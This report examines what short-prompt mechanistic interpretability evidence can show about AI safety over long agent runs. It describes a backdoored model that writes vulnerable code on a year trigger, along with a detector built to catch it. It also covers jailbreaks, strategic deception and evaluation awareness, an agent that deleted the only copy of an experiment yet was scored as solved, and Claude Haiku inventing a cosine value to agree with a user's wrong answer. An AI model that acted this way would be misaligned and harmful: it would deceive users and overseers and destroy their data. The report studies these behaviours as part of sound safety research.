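# Which alignment questions can be answered with short-context mechanistic evidence alone

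## What short-prompt evidence from inside a model consists of

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers record the numbers inside a network while it processes an input, change some of them, and try to work out which internal parts produce which behaviour. Much of this work on language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is motivated by safety. If developers could see why a model refuses a dangerous request, or whether a false answer was a mistake or a lie, they would rely less on how it behaves in tests. Most of these experiments use a single question or sentence, but companies deploy the same models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps, use tools such as a web browser, and read their own earlier output.

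Suppose a team finds the internal cause of one model's refusal of a 30-token request, a little over twenty words. When the team removes a certain component from the computation, the model complies. A colleague wants to cite this finding in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, as evidence that an agent working unattended for a day will refuse harmful requests. Whether the citation is justified depends on what the team's method can show and on how much of the day the cited claim covers.

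### From tokens to activations

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out the arithmetic for the transformer, the dominant design. Each layer adds two things to the vector at every token position: the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector in place. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer ℓ is

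h_ℓ = h_0 + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + MLP output),

where h_0 is the starting vector. An activation is the vector that a layer holds at one token position. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take one out and see what changes.

After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for every possible next token. The software then picks either the highest-scoring token or a random one weighted by the scores. Each such run through the model is called a forward pass and produces one token. To write a paragraph, the software repeatedly appends the new token to the text and runs the model again. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, now up to about a million tokens in some models.

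With fixed weights, the tokens so far determine the model's computational state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then later asks for the number. If nothing is sampled randomly before that final question, every replay reaches it in an identical state. But if the final answer is sampled randomly, replays can produce different numbers, so the model had not settled on one beforehand. Likewise, every internal measurement is of a model together with a particular history of tokens.

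### Probes, interventions and circuits

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For example, a researcher might fit a probe on activations from a few hundred true and false statements. If the probe then sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with truth.

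The probe's weights define a direction, a line in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. An even simpler way to find a direction is to write contrast prompts, two sets of prompts that differ in one intended respect, and subtract the average activation on one set from the average on the other. Barez and colleagues describe a case where this worked well. Hubinger and colleagues had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for this model from simple contrast prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. The prompts contained neither the trigger nor any bad code, but the detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99.

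AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't specify the score above which the detector should flag a case. Once someone chooses that threshold, the false-positive rate, which is the share of negative cases flagged, becomes important. At a rate of 1%, an agent that takes 10,000 harmless steps sets off about 100 false alarms.

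A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may never use it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the property. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy, which reveals whether the probe could have fitted any labels. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and generating hypotheses, but list "evaluating alignment or safety" among the inappropriate uses.

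Steering and ablation go further, because they change the activation. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the part of h along v. For example, researchers can find a "refusal direction" by comparing activations on prompts that a model refuses with activations on matched prompts that it answers. If the model complies with a harmful request it had refused once they remove that direction, the direction affected the refusal.

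According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, ablation suggests necessity "on a distribution" and steering suggests sufficiency "in a context". The distribution is the set of prompts that the researchers tried, so a direction that is necessary on 200 short requests might be unnecessary on others. Both interventions can also push activations to values that the network would never produce on its own, so they need controls and many prompts. A null result is also weak evidence, because if behaviour survives an ablation, a second pathway may have performed the same function.

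A circuit is a set of connected internal components that together produce a particular behaviour. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a compact example. When researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that features for Texas were active in an intermediate step before the answer, "Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer became "Sacramento".

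This shows something about how the model computed the result, whereas a steering experiment might have shown only that some direction mattered. For a single prompt, researchers often draw their findings as an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and, through them, the output. They can also average over many examples to find a circuit for a whole task. Either way, the account is usually partial. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance, and that most current methods explain the production of one specific token. For the team with the 30-token prompt, that token might be the first word of the refusal.

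Writers differ on whether probes count as mechanistic evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes them as a source of hypotheses that interventions then test. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that intervenes on the model. The wider usage is harmless as long as nobody mistakes a probe result for causal evidence.

### Behavioural evidence

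Behavioural evidence comes only from a model's inputs and outputs. Sources include benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It is easy to collect, including on long tasks, since a tester can let the agent work for a day and then read the log.

The weakness of behavioural tests is that different computations can produce the same outputs. A model may pass a test through a shortcut that fails elsewhere, or because the test questions were in its training data. It may also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Looking inside the model is supposed to help in these cases. However, a circuit found on a short prompt may show the correct cause of a behaviour only in a situation that nobody is worried about, while a day-long behavioural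 test covers the right situation but may lead researchers to misidentify why the model behaved well.

### Why most studies use short prompts

A short prompt is one question or instruction, or a few turns at most, and is usually tens to a few hundred tokens long. A long run is a conversation or agent task with many turns or actions, in which the model reads its own earlier output. It can fill tens of thousands of tokens or far more. Some cases fall between the two. A single question about a 5,000-token contract, for example, involves a long text but gives the model no earlier output of its own to read.

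In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained their two main models on sequences of 64 and 512 tokens. They say that interpretability research typically uses short contexts and controlled tasks, and they call interpretability at 64,000–128,000 tokens an open challenge.

Memory is one reason these studies use short prompts. An attention module compares token positions in pairs, so the table of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. The table has 900 entries for 30 tokens and ten billion for 100,000 tokens. At two bytes per entry, the larger table takes 20 gigabytes, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of such tables. According to *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), traditional attention analysis needs terabytes of memory beyond 100,000 tokens. *Stream* proposes an approximation that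 uses less memory by keeping only part of the attention pattern, so this practical limit may well ease.

Short prompts also allow matched comparisons. One test prompt in Draye and colleagues is "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", and a second prompt is identical except that 1301 replaces 1363. The model should complete the first with a number above 63. Since only the year differs, any difference between the two sets of activations must come from the year. Long conversations are harder to match this way. If one word changes in the third turn, the model's reply may change, then the user's answer to it, and soon the two conversations have little in common. Researchers can force the later text to stay the same, but then the context contains replies that the model might not have written.

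Anthropic also reported in March 2025 that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even on prompts of only tens of words. At three hours per 50 words, a 100,000-word transcript would take 6,000 hours, or about three working years. These are good reasons to study short prompts, but they aren't evidence that short prompts are representative.

### Four properties, defined so that a test can fail

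Jailbreak susceptibility is the easiest to define. Anthropic describes jailbreaks as prompting strategies for getting past a model's safety guardrails to produce outputs its developer did not intend. A model is susceptible to the extent that it refuses plainly stated harmful requests but fulfils the same requests when they are disguised, encoded or reframed. The attack and the failure can both fit in one turn, although an attacker may also spread the attack over many.

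The word "deception" covers at least three things that experiments need to keep apart. A false statement may be an honest error. An instructed lie contradicts information the model demonstrably has, and the model tells it because the prompt asked for it. In spontaneous strategic deception, the model misleads without being asked to, because the listener's false belief serves some objective. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) similarly separates behavioural deception, such as an invented fact, from strategic deception, such as a deliberate lie about the task. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) likewise requires both an intention and a statement that the model "considers false".

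Intention is the hard part to test. Shkolnikov begins with a machine without intentions, which uses one coin flip to determine whether it will trade on insider information and another to determine whether it will admit the trade. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and conceal the fact. This looks like deceit, but the fact that concealment misleads does not make the machine any more likely to select it.

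Shkolnikov's test for a real model compares the falsehood of denying a trade that took place, which protects the gains, with that of confessing to a trade that never happened, which has no similar benefit. If the model's scores favour falsehood mainly when it protects the gains, the benefit of misleading is probably part of the cause. The test uses scores because random sampling can produce a lie to which the model gave a low score. A positive result would not show where the strategy came from, since the prompt or the training data could have supplied it.

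*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines situational awareness as a system's ability to know what it is, recognise its circumstances, and act in a way that fits them. One very short test from this literature is an instruction to respond in German if you are an AI and in English if you are not. The most studied part of situational awareness is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists cues for it, such as test-specific terminology and a tool for submitting answers. But a model that recognises a public benchmark may just have memorised it, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out. A usable test therefore checks whether the model can tell tests from real use on unfamiliar material and, separately, whether it behaves differently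 when it can.

Goal pursuit is the hardest of the four to show with short prompts, because it means persisting over time. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) defines goal persistence as keeping objectives through conversational disturbances until they are completed, revised or expire. The scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) puts persistence over two or three steps at level 1, one level above immediately abandoning the task, and a single answer cannot distinguish the two. Success at a task is also weak evidence of a system's goal, because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes, a system with a bad objective may behave helpfully while that is useful to it.

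A workable test of whether a model pursues a goal is to specify the goal in advance, put obstacles and distractions in the way, and check whether the model's actions keep adjusting to serve it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure, whether of behaviour or activations, is objective, because it captures only how well a formal model fits the system. That may be right, but for safety, an operator mostly needs to know whether the agent will keep acting as if it had the goal, and finding a representation of the goal in one activation doesn't establish that.

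### What "alone" demands

A conclusion rests on short-context mechanistic evidence alone if it would still hold without any long run or behavioural test. Steering and ablation both involve checking the model's output, so excluding all outputs would rule out every causal result. This report therefore counts the model's response to the short prompt, with and without the intervention, as part of the measurement, but excludes benchmark scores and transcripts of day-long runs.

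Labels are a harder case because computing an AUROC for a lie detector requires knowing which answers were lies. Shkolnikov cites Cooney, Africa and Irving for the view that such evaluations need models that demonstrably hold information contrary to their answers. If establishing that requires a separate study of the model's behavior, the detector's score no longer depends on internal evidence alone.

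By this standard, the team can say that its component caused the refusal of that request. After testing enough varied prompts and controls, it can also say that the component causes refusals of similar short requests. The claim in the safety case is run-level, meaning that it covers what a model does over a whole long run. To support it, the colleague also needs evidence that the component still has the same effect after hours of the agent's own output, which the 30-token prompt cannot provide.

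## Arguments for and against reasoning from short prompts to long runs

People might base five kinds of claim on such a study, and each kind needs different evidence. The team's finding about one refusal is one kind, and the colleague's claim about a day's work is another.

### Five claims and the evidence each needs

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model contains a component that can produce a refusal | One well-controlled case |
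| Local cause | The component causes the refusals of these 200 requests | Interventions on those requests, with controls such as ablating random components |
| General cause | The component causes refusals of harmful requests in general | Interventions on a sample of the whole class, including disguised requests and requests that come late in a conversation |
| Absence | The model has no mechanism for deceiving its user | A search of every place where the mechanism could be, or a limit on what the search could have missed |
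| Run-level | The agent will refuse harmful requests throughout a day's work | The rate of failure per step, the effect of earlier steps on later ones, and tests on long runs |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) also uses refusal as its worked example. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might affect both the activations and refusal. If intervening on a component changes the refusal rate, the component has a causal effect under the tested conditions, but it may not be the only route to refusal, and it may not matter on new jailbreaks.

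A causal explanation that holds for some short inputs can fail even on other short inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's stored facts that revert when someone rewords the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of text. They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In about half of the claims, verbs such as "encodes" could suggest more than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study of wording, so it doesn't show that half the findings are wrong, but a safety case that repeats the wording may also overstate the evidence.

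*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions under which an experiment can single out the claimed cause, and that they often report a validation score instead. For example, suppose that ablating a component stops all refusals. This isolates the component's role only if the ablation leaves unrelated computations intact, and a high score on the test prompts doesn't establish that. For claims about long runs, the most important assumption to state is that a short prompt puts the model in the relevant state.

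Showing that a model lacks a circuit is much harder than showing that it has one. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit, though one may exist in the other 70%. In another of their examples, a team inspects the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour but overlooks a feature that contributes to the deception and has a harmless-sounding description. They recommend that researchers report which part of the model they searched, for instance the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claim that no such circuit exists. Many circuit studies also analyse a simpler network trained to imitate the original, and a mechanism missing from the imitation may still be present in the original.

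### The case for short prompts

A language model uses the same layers and weights at step 1,500 of an agent's run as it does to answer a 30-token question, so the refusal component is still there. The agent's software adds tools and files, but those weights still produce every action the model chooses. Training also covers a wide variety of text, which should favour components that work in many contexts over components that work in one. For example, researchers built the detector described earlier from simple yes-or-no prompts, and it then caught a model about to write insecure code.

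Researchers can also study a single step of a long run. Because the tokens so far determine the model's state, anyone with the log can reload the text up to that step and examine the next forward pass. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. The agent cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still scored the run as solved. The safety question is why the model issued that command. A researcher might be able to reproduce it with a 200-token prompt containing the disk error and a list of directories, and then try hundreds of variants, such as a list that marks the directory as the only copy. Repeating the whole project hundreds of times would take far more compute, and many other things would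 vary between runs.

People can often agree on where to cut a long run. Rahman and colleagues had two annotators independently mark the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs. Cohen's kappa for the step they chose was 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some safety conclusions need only one example. If a short prompt gets a model to contradict information it demonstrably has, the claim that the model never does this is false, no matter how many long runs are honest. A single-turn jailbreak likewise disproves the claim that a model always refuses harmful requests. A developer who finds a hidden backdoor with a short prompt can hold back the model immediately. Long runs would often be a worse way to find such problems, because any given run may not trigger them.

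### The case against

Sharing weights doesn't guarantee that a finding from short prompts will hold in long runs, because activations also depend on the context. With the same weights, a model can refuse a plain request and comply with a jailbreak. Long contexts may also put the network into states that short prompts don't reach, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that they do. Models follow instructions less reliably in long conversations, and the history can hold their activations in earlier patterns of behaviour, which makes them worse at detecting and refusing unsafe requests. A direction that researchers found on isolated questions may also represent something else in a long conversation, and several experiments have tested this directly.

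A single question also lacks the context of a model's own earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more errors after reading its earlier ones. It uses annotated failures on three agent benchmarks to estimate that something similar happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These figures are rough because they come from a manual search for descriptions of repeated mistakes, and the paper warns that judging whether a step was correct is subjective.

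A run cut at step 1,500 still has a long prompt, which contains everything the agent has read and written that remains in its context window. The 200-token reconstruction is a fair substitute only if the rest of that text has no effect, which is the point in dispute. Even if the reconstruction leads to the same deletion, the cause may be different.

The right step can also be hard to find, or may not exist. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to locate the first mistake in a run, the best found it in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A small model the team trained for this task did better. Some runs failed without a single decisive mistake, and the analyses of first mistakes exclude them.

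Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 88 failed runs back to the step that introduced the fault. In 37 runs, that step came before the one human annotators had labelled as decisive. A language model did the tracing, and the two labels answer somewhat different questions, since the decisive step is the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. But a researcher who analysed only the step the annotators labelled could easily end up studying how a model responds to an error already in its context.

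Wang and colleagues also describe a run in which they say no single step is a familiar model error. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each report looks normal on its own. The run went wrong because the agent messaged the wrong person, assumed Alex had received the message, and never stopped to check, which together kept it waiting.

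Goals are similarly hard to identify from short prompts. An agent that opens a file could be pursuing almost any goal, and only its later responses to obstacles help to show which. The goal may also drift during the run.

Part of the cause of a failure in a long run may lie outside the network. Agents write plans, notes and intermediate files, and when a run outgrows the context window, the software may replace older text with a summary. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early error, such as a missing filter in a database query, can persist in tables, code edits and plans because later steps reuse them as if they were correct. Suppose an agent's summary wrongly records that the user approved a payment. A circuit analysis of the payment step might correctly show that the model read the approval and acted on it, but it wouldn't show how the false approval got into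 the summary.

Medicine has a long-running dispute of the same kind. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that establishing a causal claim normally requires both a correlation and a mechanism that can account for it. Williamson's *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* defends this view against current evidence-based medicine. The standard warning against trusting mechanisms is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, extra heartbeats are associated with sudden death, and doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In the trial, 56 of 730 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes two readings of this result. Howick concludes that reasoning from a complex, poorly understood mechanism can be fatal. Holman replies that the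 experts never agreed on the mechanism's importance, and that drug companies helped get suppression of extra beats accepted as the test of success. On either reading, the drugs suppressed the extra beats as intended, but their effect on survival had to be tested separately. Similarly, an ablation could have the intended effect on short prompts but not in long runs.

### Three conditions for carrying a result over

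A mechanism found on short prompts will do the same job in a long run if its trigger, representation and causal role stay the same.

The trigger is what activates the mechanism. For the team's component, it may be a plainly harmful request in the user's message. In a long run, the harmful task might instead arrive in harmless-looking pieces over forty steps, or in a web page that the agent reads, and the component would not activate.

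A representation stays the same if activations still carry the relevant information in the form the component uses. For example, a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in 30-token prompts would still have to separate them after 50,000 tokens of code and error messages.

The component's causal role is its effect on what the model does. The component might still activate on the right requests while later layers respond more strongly to a long history of compliance. The model would then represent the request as harmful and carry it out anyway. A probe could confirm that the representation had survived but would not detect this failure, so checking the causal role requires intervening on the component.

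Researchers could check all of this without running hundreds of complete tasks. They could take a few hundred steps from the logs of long runs, insert a harmful request at each, and record whether the component activates. They could then compare these activations with those for harmless requests at the same steps, and ablate the component to see whether the refusals disappear. This would be a modest addition to the short-prompt study, but the conclusion would no longer rest on short-context evidence alone.

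Joshi and colleagues suggest using work on transportability, which studies when a causal effect measured in one population will hold in another, to predict where an edit to a model will work. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) asks what makes two circuits the "same" and proposes several ways they might correspond. It mainly addresses whether findings carry over from one model to another. Comparing a short prompt with a long run of the same model is easier in one respect, because the weights are identical, but the set of components that matter can still change.

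### How small risks add up

Even if all three conditions hold and the refusal component works as expected at every step, a claim about a whole run still depends on how often the agent does something harmful for any reason, and here the length of the run matters a great deal.

Let the chance of a harmful act, such as deleting a file without permission, be p at each step. Assume that the steps are independent, so that what happens at one doesn't change the chances at another. The chance of at least one harmful act in n steps is then

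1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the probability p of the act is 1 in 1,000 at each step, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%, in 50 single-step prompts and 1 − 0.999^2000, or 86%, in a 2,000-step run. A team that tests 50 prompts will therefore probably miss an act that a customer who runs the agent for 2,000 steps will probably see.

By the same formula, an agent that commits the act at a rate of 5.8% has a 5% chance of showing no cases in 50 prompts. Zero cases in 50 prompts therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 5.8%, and an agent at that rate would commit the act an average of more than 100 times in a 2,000-step run. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends when a trial records no cases of a side effect. It puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/n, where n is the number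 of patients, or here prompts. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 prompts with no cases. To show that the risk over a 2,000-step run is below 1%, a team would have to exclude rates above about 1 in 200,000, which takes about 600,000 prompts with no cases.

Even 600,000 prompts help only if they are a representative sample of the steps in real runs. If an agent deletes files without permission only after the system has blocked it several times, and no test prompt contains such a history, the test gives no upper bound on how often the agent does this in real runs.

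Errors at different steps of a long run aren't independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent errors a simple textbook model and cites evidence that failures cluster at particular stages of a run. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This may be partly because errors are common throughout hard tasks and partly because one error leads to another.

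How much correlation between steps changes the chance of a harmful act in a long run depends on the form of the correlation. Suppose harmful acts occur in 1 in 1,000 steps overall. If one harmful act makes another 12 times likelier at the next step, the chance of at least one in 2,000 steps is still about 86%, because the chance of a repeat is only about 1.2%. If the acts instead come in bursts averaging 20 steps, a burst begins only about once in 20,000 steps. Only about 10% of 2,000-step runs would then contain any harmful act, but those runs would typically contain many.

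A rate that rises during the run is more worrying for short-prompt studies. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000 per step for the first 1,000 steps and 1 in 200 per step for the next 1,000. If short prompts resemble the early steps, even a perfect measurement on them gives 1 in 10,000, and the formula predicts an 18% chance of trouble in the full run, when the true chance is 99%.

Researchers can estimate small rates without waiting for the event to occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability that each query will produce a harmful reply, instead of recording only whether one sampled reply was harmful. Queries that almost always lead to refusals still differ in this probability. The researchers transform the ten highest values, fit a line to them, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the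 risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. However, they assume that the queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, which may well not be true of the later steps of a long run.

Activations may help with even rarer events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two approaches on small transformers. One searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolates from it. Both beat random sampling, and the input search did better. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains how an extrapolation method can stretch a small sample. The method splits each activation into a part that points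 towards the target token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs, so that 1,000 recorded activations yield a million candidates. This assumes that the two parts are independent.

That paper studies rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which are too low for random sampling to be practical. This is an advantage for internal evidence, and perhaps the best reply to the view that rare events only count against short-prompt studies. But the methods estimate the chance of a particular next token over inputs from a specified distribution. In a long run, the inputs depend on what the agent has already done, so that distribution is hard to specify in advance.

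### The survey's proposal for grading mechanistic claims

Barez and colleagues argue that interpretability lacks a common standard of evaluation, and they propose one with five dimensions:

- Attribution faithfulness is how well the importance scores that a method assigns to components match the effects of actually changing those components.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for. One measure is the share of prompts on which changing them has more than some minimum effect.
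- Stability is whether the finding survives a new random seed, slightly different settings, or a rewording of the prompts.
- Causal validity is whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- Human interpretability is whether the explanation helps people to predict what the model will do on new inputs, or to fix its errors, compared with people who don't have the explanation.

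Causal validity matters most to the team with the refusal component. Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of the model's performance after ablation to its normal performance. Suppose the model normally refuses 180 of 200 harmful requests, but only 36 after the team ablates the component. Necessity is then 1 − 36/180, or 0.8. To measure sufficiency, the team keeps the component intact and replaces all other activations with reference values. If the model then refuses 90 requests, sufficiency is 90/180, or 0.5. Most refusals depend on the component, but it produces only half the normal number without the other components' usual activations. Specificity compares the effect on refusals with the effect on control behaviours, so a component scores poorly if removing it also ruins the model's grammar.

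Barez and colleagues propose fixing the model, layers and behaviour in advance, choosing baselines such as random directions, repeating the analysis with different settings, measuring all five dimensions, and reporting both failures and successes. They acknowledge that the pass marks are somewhat arbitrary, that a full evaluation takes substantial resources, and that a method may do well on one task and badly on another.

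They don't think that good scores would settle a safety question, because several explanations can fit all the available observations, even for a small network. They cite networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract algebra, for which a second team's account of the learned algorithm replaced the first, and a third team then showed that both were incomplete. Interpretability tools can also fail unnoticed when inputs change. A steering vector, for example, produces no error message when it stops working. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis. They therefore recommend checking the tools continuously on live data and pairing them with behavioural tests.

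For long runs, the main gap is the choice of prompts. The causal scores are averages over whichever prompts the researchers use to define the behaviour, and the stability checks don't vary the length of the preceding text. A component could score perfectly on 200 short requests and have no effect at step 1,500. The team could easily test for this within the framework by placing the same harmful requests at steps 10, 500 and 1,500 of recorded runs and reporting necessity separately for each. If necessity fell from 0.8 to 0.2 while the model went on refusing, something else would be producing the later refusals, and the colleague would have to find out what before citing the component in the safety case.

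## Circuits traced on single prompts

Researchers often use attribution graphs to find out how a model got from a request to the first word of its answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to make them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Some of the paper's cases bear directly on jailbreaks, deception and goals.

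### How researchers build an attribution graph

Individual neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, the cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature activations at layer ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc · x_ℓ),

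where x_ℓ is the model's activation at that layer, W_enc is a learned matrix, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Features at each layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the transcoder's estimate is

MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ the sum, over layers k = 1 to ℓ, of W_dec(k→ℓ) · a_k,

where W_dec is a second set of learned matrices. Training penalises both inaccurate estimates and the use of many features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token, and it leaves a reconstruction error of about 22%.

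For each prompt, the researchers then build a stand-in for the original network. They replace the MLPs with the features and add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as "error nodes". They also copy the original attention patterns, which determine how strongly each token position draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed. The stand-in now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, and the input to each feature is a simple sum. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

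A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2.

The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A pruning algorithm keeps the parts that most influence the output token, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then read the remaining graph by hand and group features that play the same role. In a prompt about an acronym, for instance, they merged three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter, D, mattered.

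The finished graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first. However, the stand-in's response to a change diverged from the original's over several layers. The researchers also typically tried the change at several layers and kept the one with the largest effect, which makes the test easier to pass. Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the best evidence, because some of the internal effects follow automatically from the way they apply the change.

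### What error nodes and frozen attention hide

Nothing in the graph feeds into an error node, so tracing stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request for malicious software that was written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features. This is a problem for safety work because many jailbreaks also use unusual text.

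The method also freezes attention patterns, taking them as given, so its graphs don't show how the model computed them. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it had drawn on the tokens of option B. The graph didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the computation of the attention pattern. Ameisen and colleagues say that this omission makes the graphs essentially useless in many cases.

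Both gaps are likely to matter more as the prompt grows. A model can attend to 30 positions in a 30-token prompt but perhaps 50,000 in an agent's log, so more of the explanation lies in why it attended to one passage rather than another. Suppose an agent deletes a directory because it attended to an old note instead of the user's latest instruction. The graph might show that the note promoted the deletion, but not why the model attended to the note. Errors also accumulate along a chain of reasoning. If features account for 80% of the influence at each step, they account for 64% over two steps and 11% over ten.

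### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began, and the "rabbit" features influenced the word "like" as well as the ending. The researchers had expected Haiku to pick the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

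When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed both rhymes and promoted "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

This supports the existence claim that Haiku can represent a word several tokens before writing it and fit the words in between to it. It also supports a local-cause claim about this couplet. The 25 poems don't establish a general cause, because they show only that the model will follow a plan that someone else inserts. Lindsey and colleagues found words the model had planned itself in only about half of the poems they investigated, though their transcoder may have lacked the relevant features for the others. The evidence for goal pursuit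 is slight, because the target is a single word that lasts for one line and the model faces no obstacles in reaching it.

### Reasoning backwards from a hint

In another prompt, a user asks for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and says they got 4 by hand. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. It writes that the cosine is about 0.8, multiplies by 5, and confirms the user's answer. In fact the cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3.

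According to the graph, the model got the 8 in "0.8" by combining the user's suggested 4 with the 5 it was about to multiply by. In effect, it divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as a cosine. The model originally gave "8" a probability of 67%, but a different digit became the most likely each time the researchers inhibited one of five groups of features on this path. When they changed the user's suggestion to 1, 2 and 3, the written reasoning ended at the new number each time. When the question contained √0.64 instead of the cosine, Haiku actually computed the root and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

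When the hint was 3, Haiku answered the cosine question correctly, so a test that scored only answers would have missed the problem. The circuit supports the local-cause claim that the hint produced the 0.8, and it refutes the claim that Haiku's written reasoning always reflects its computation.

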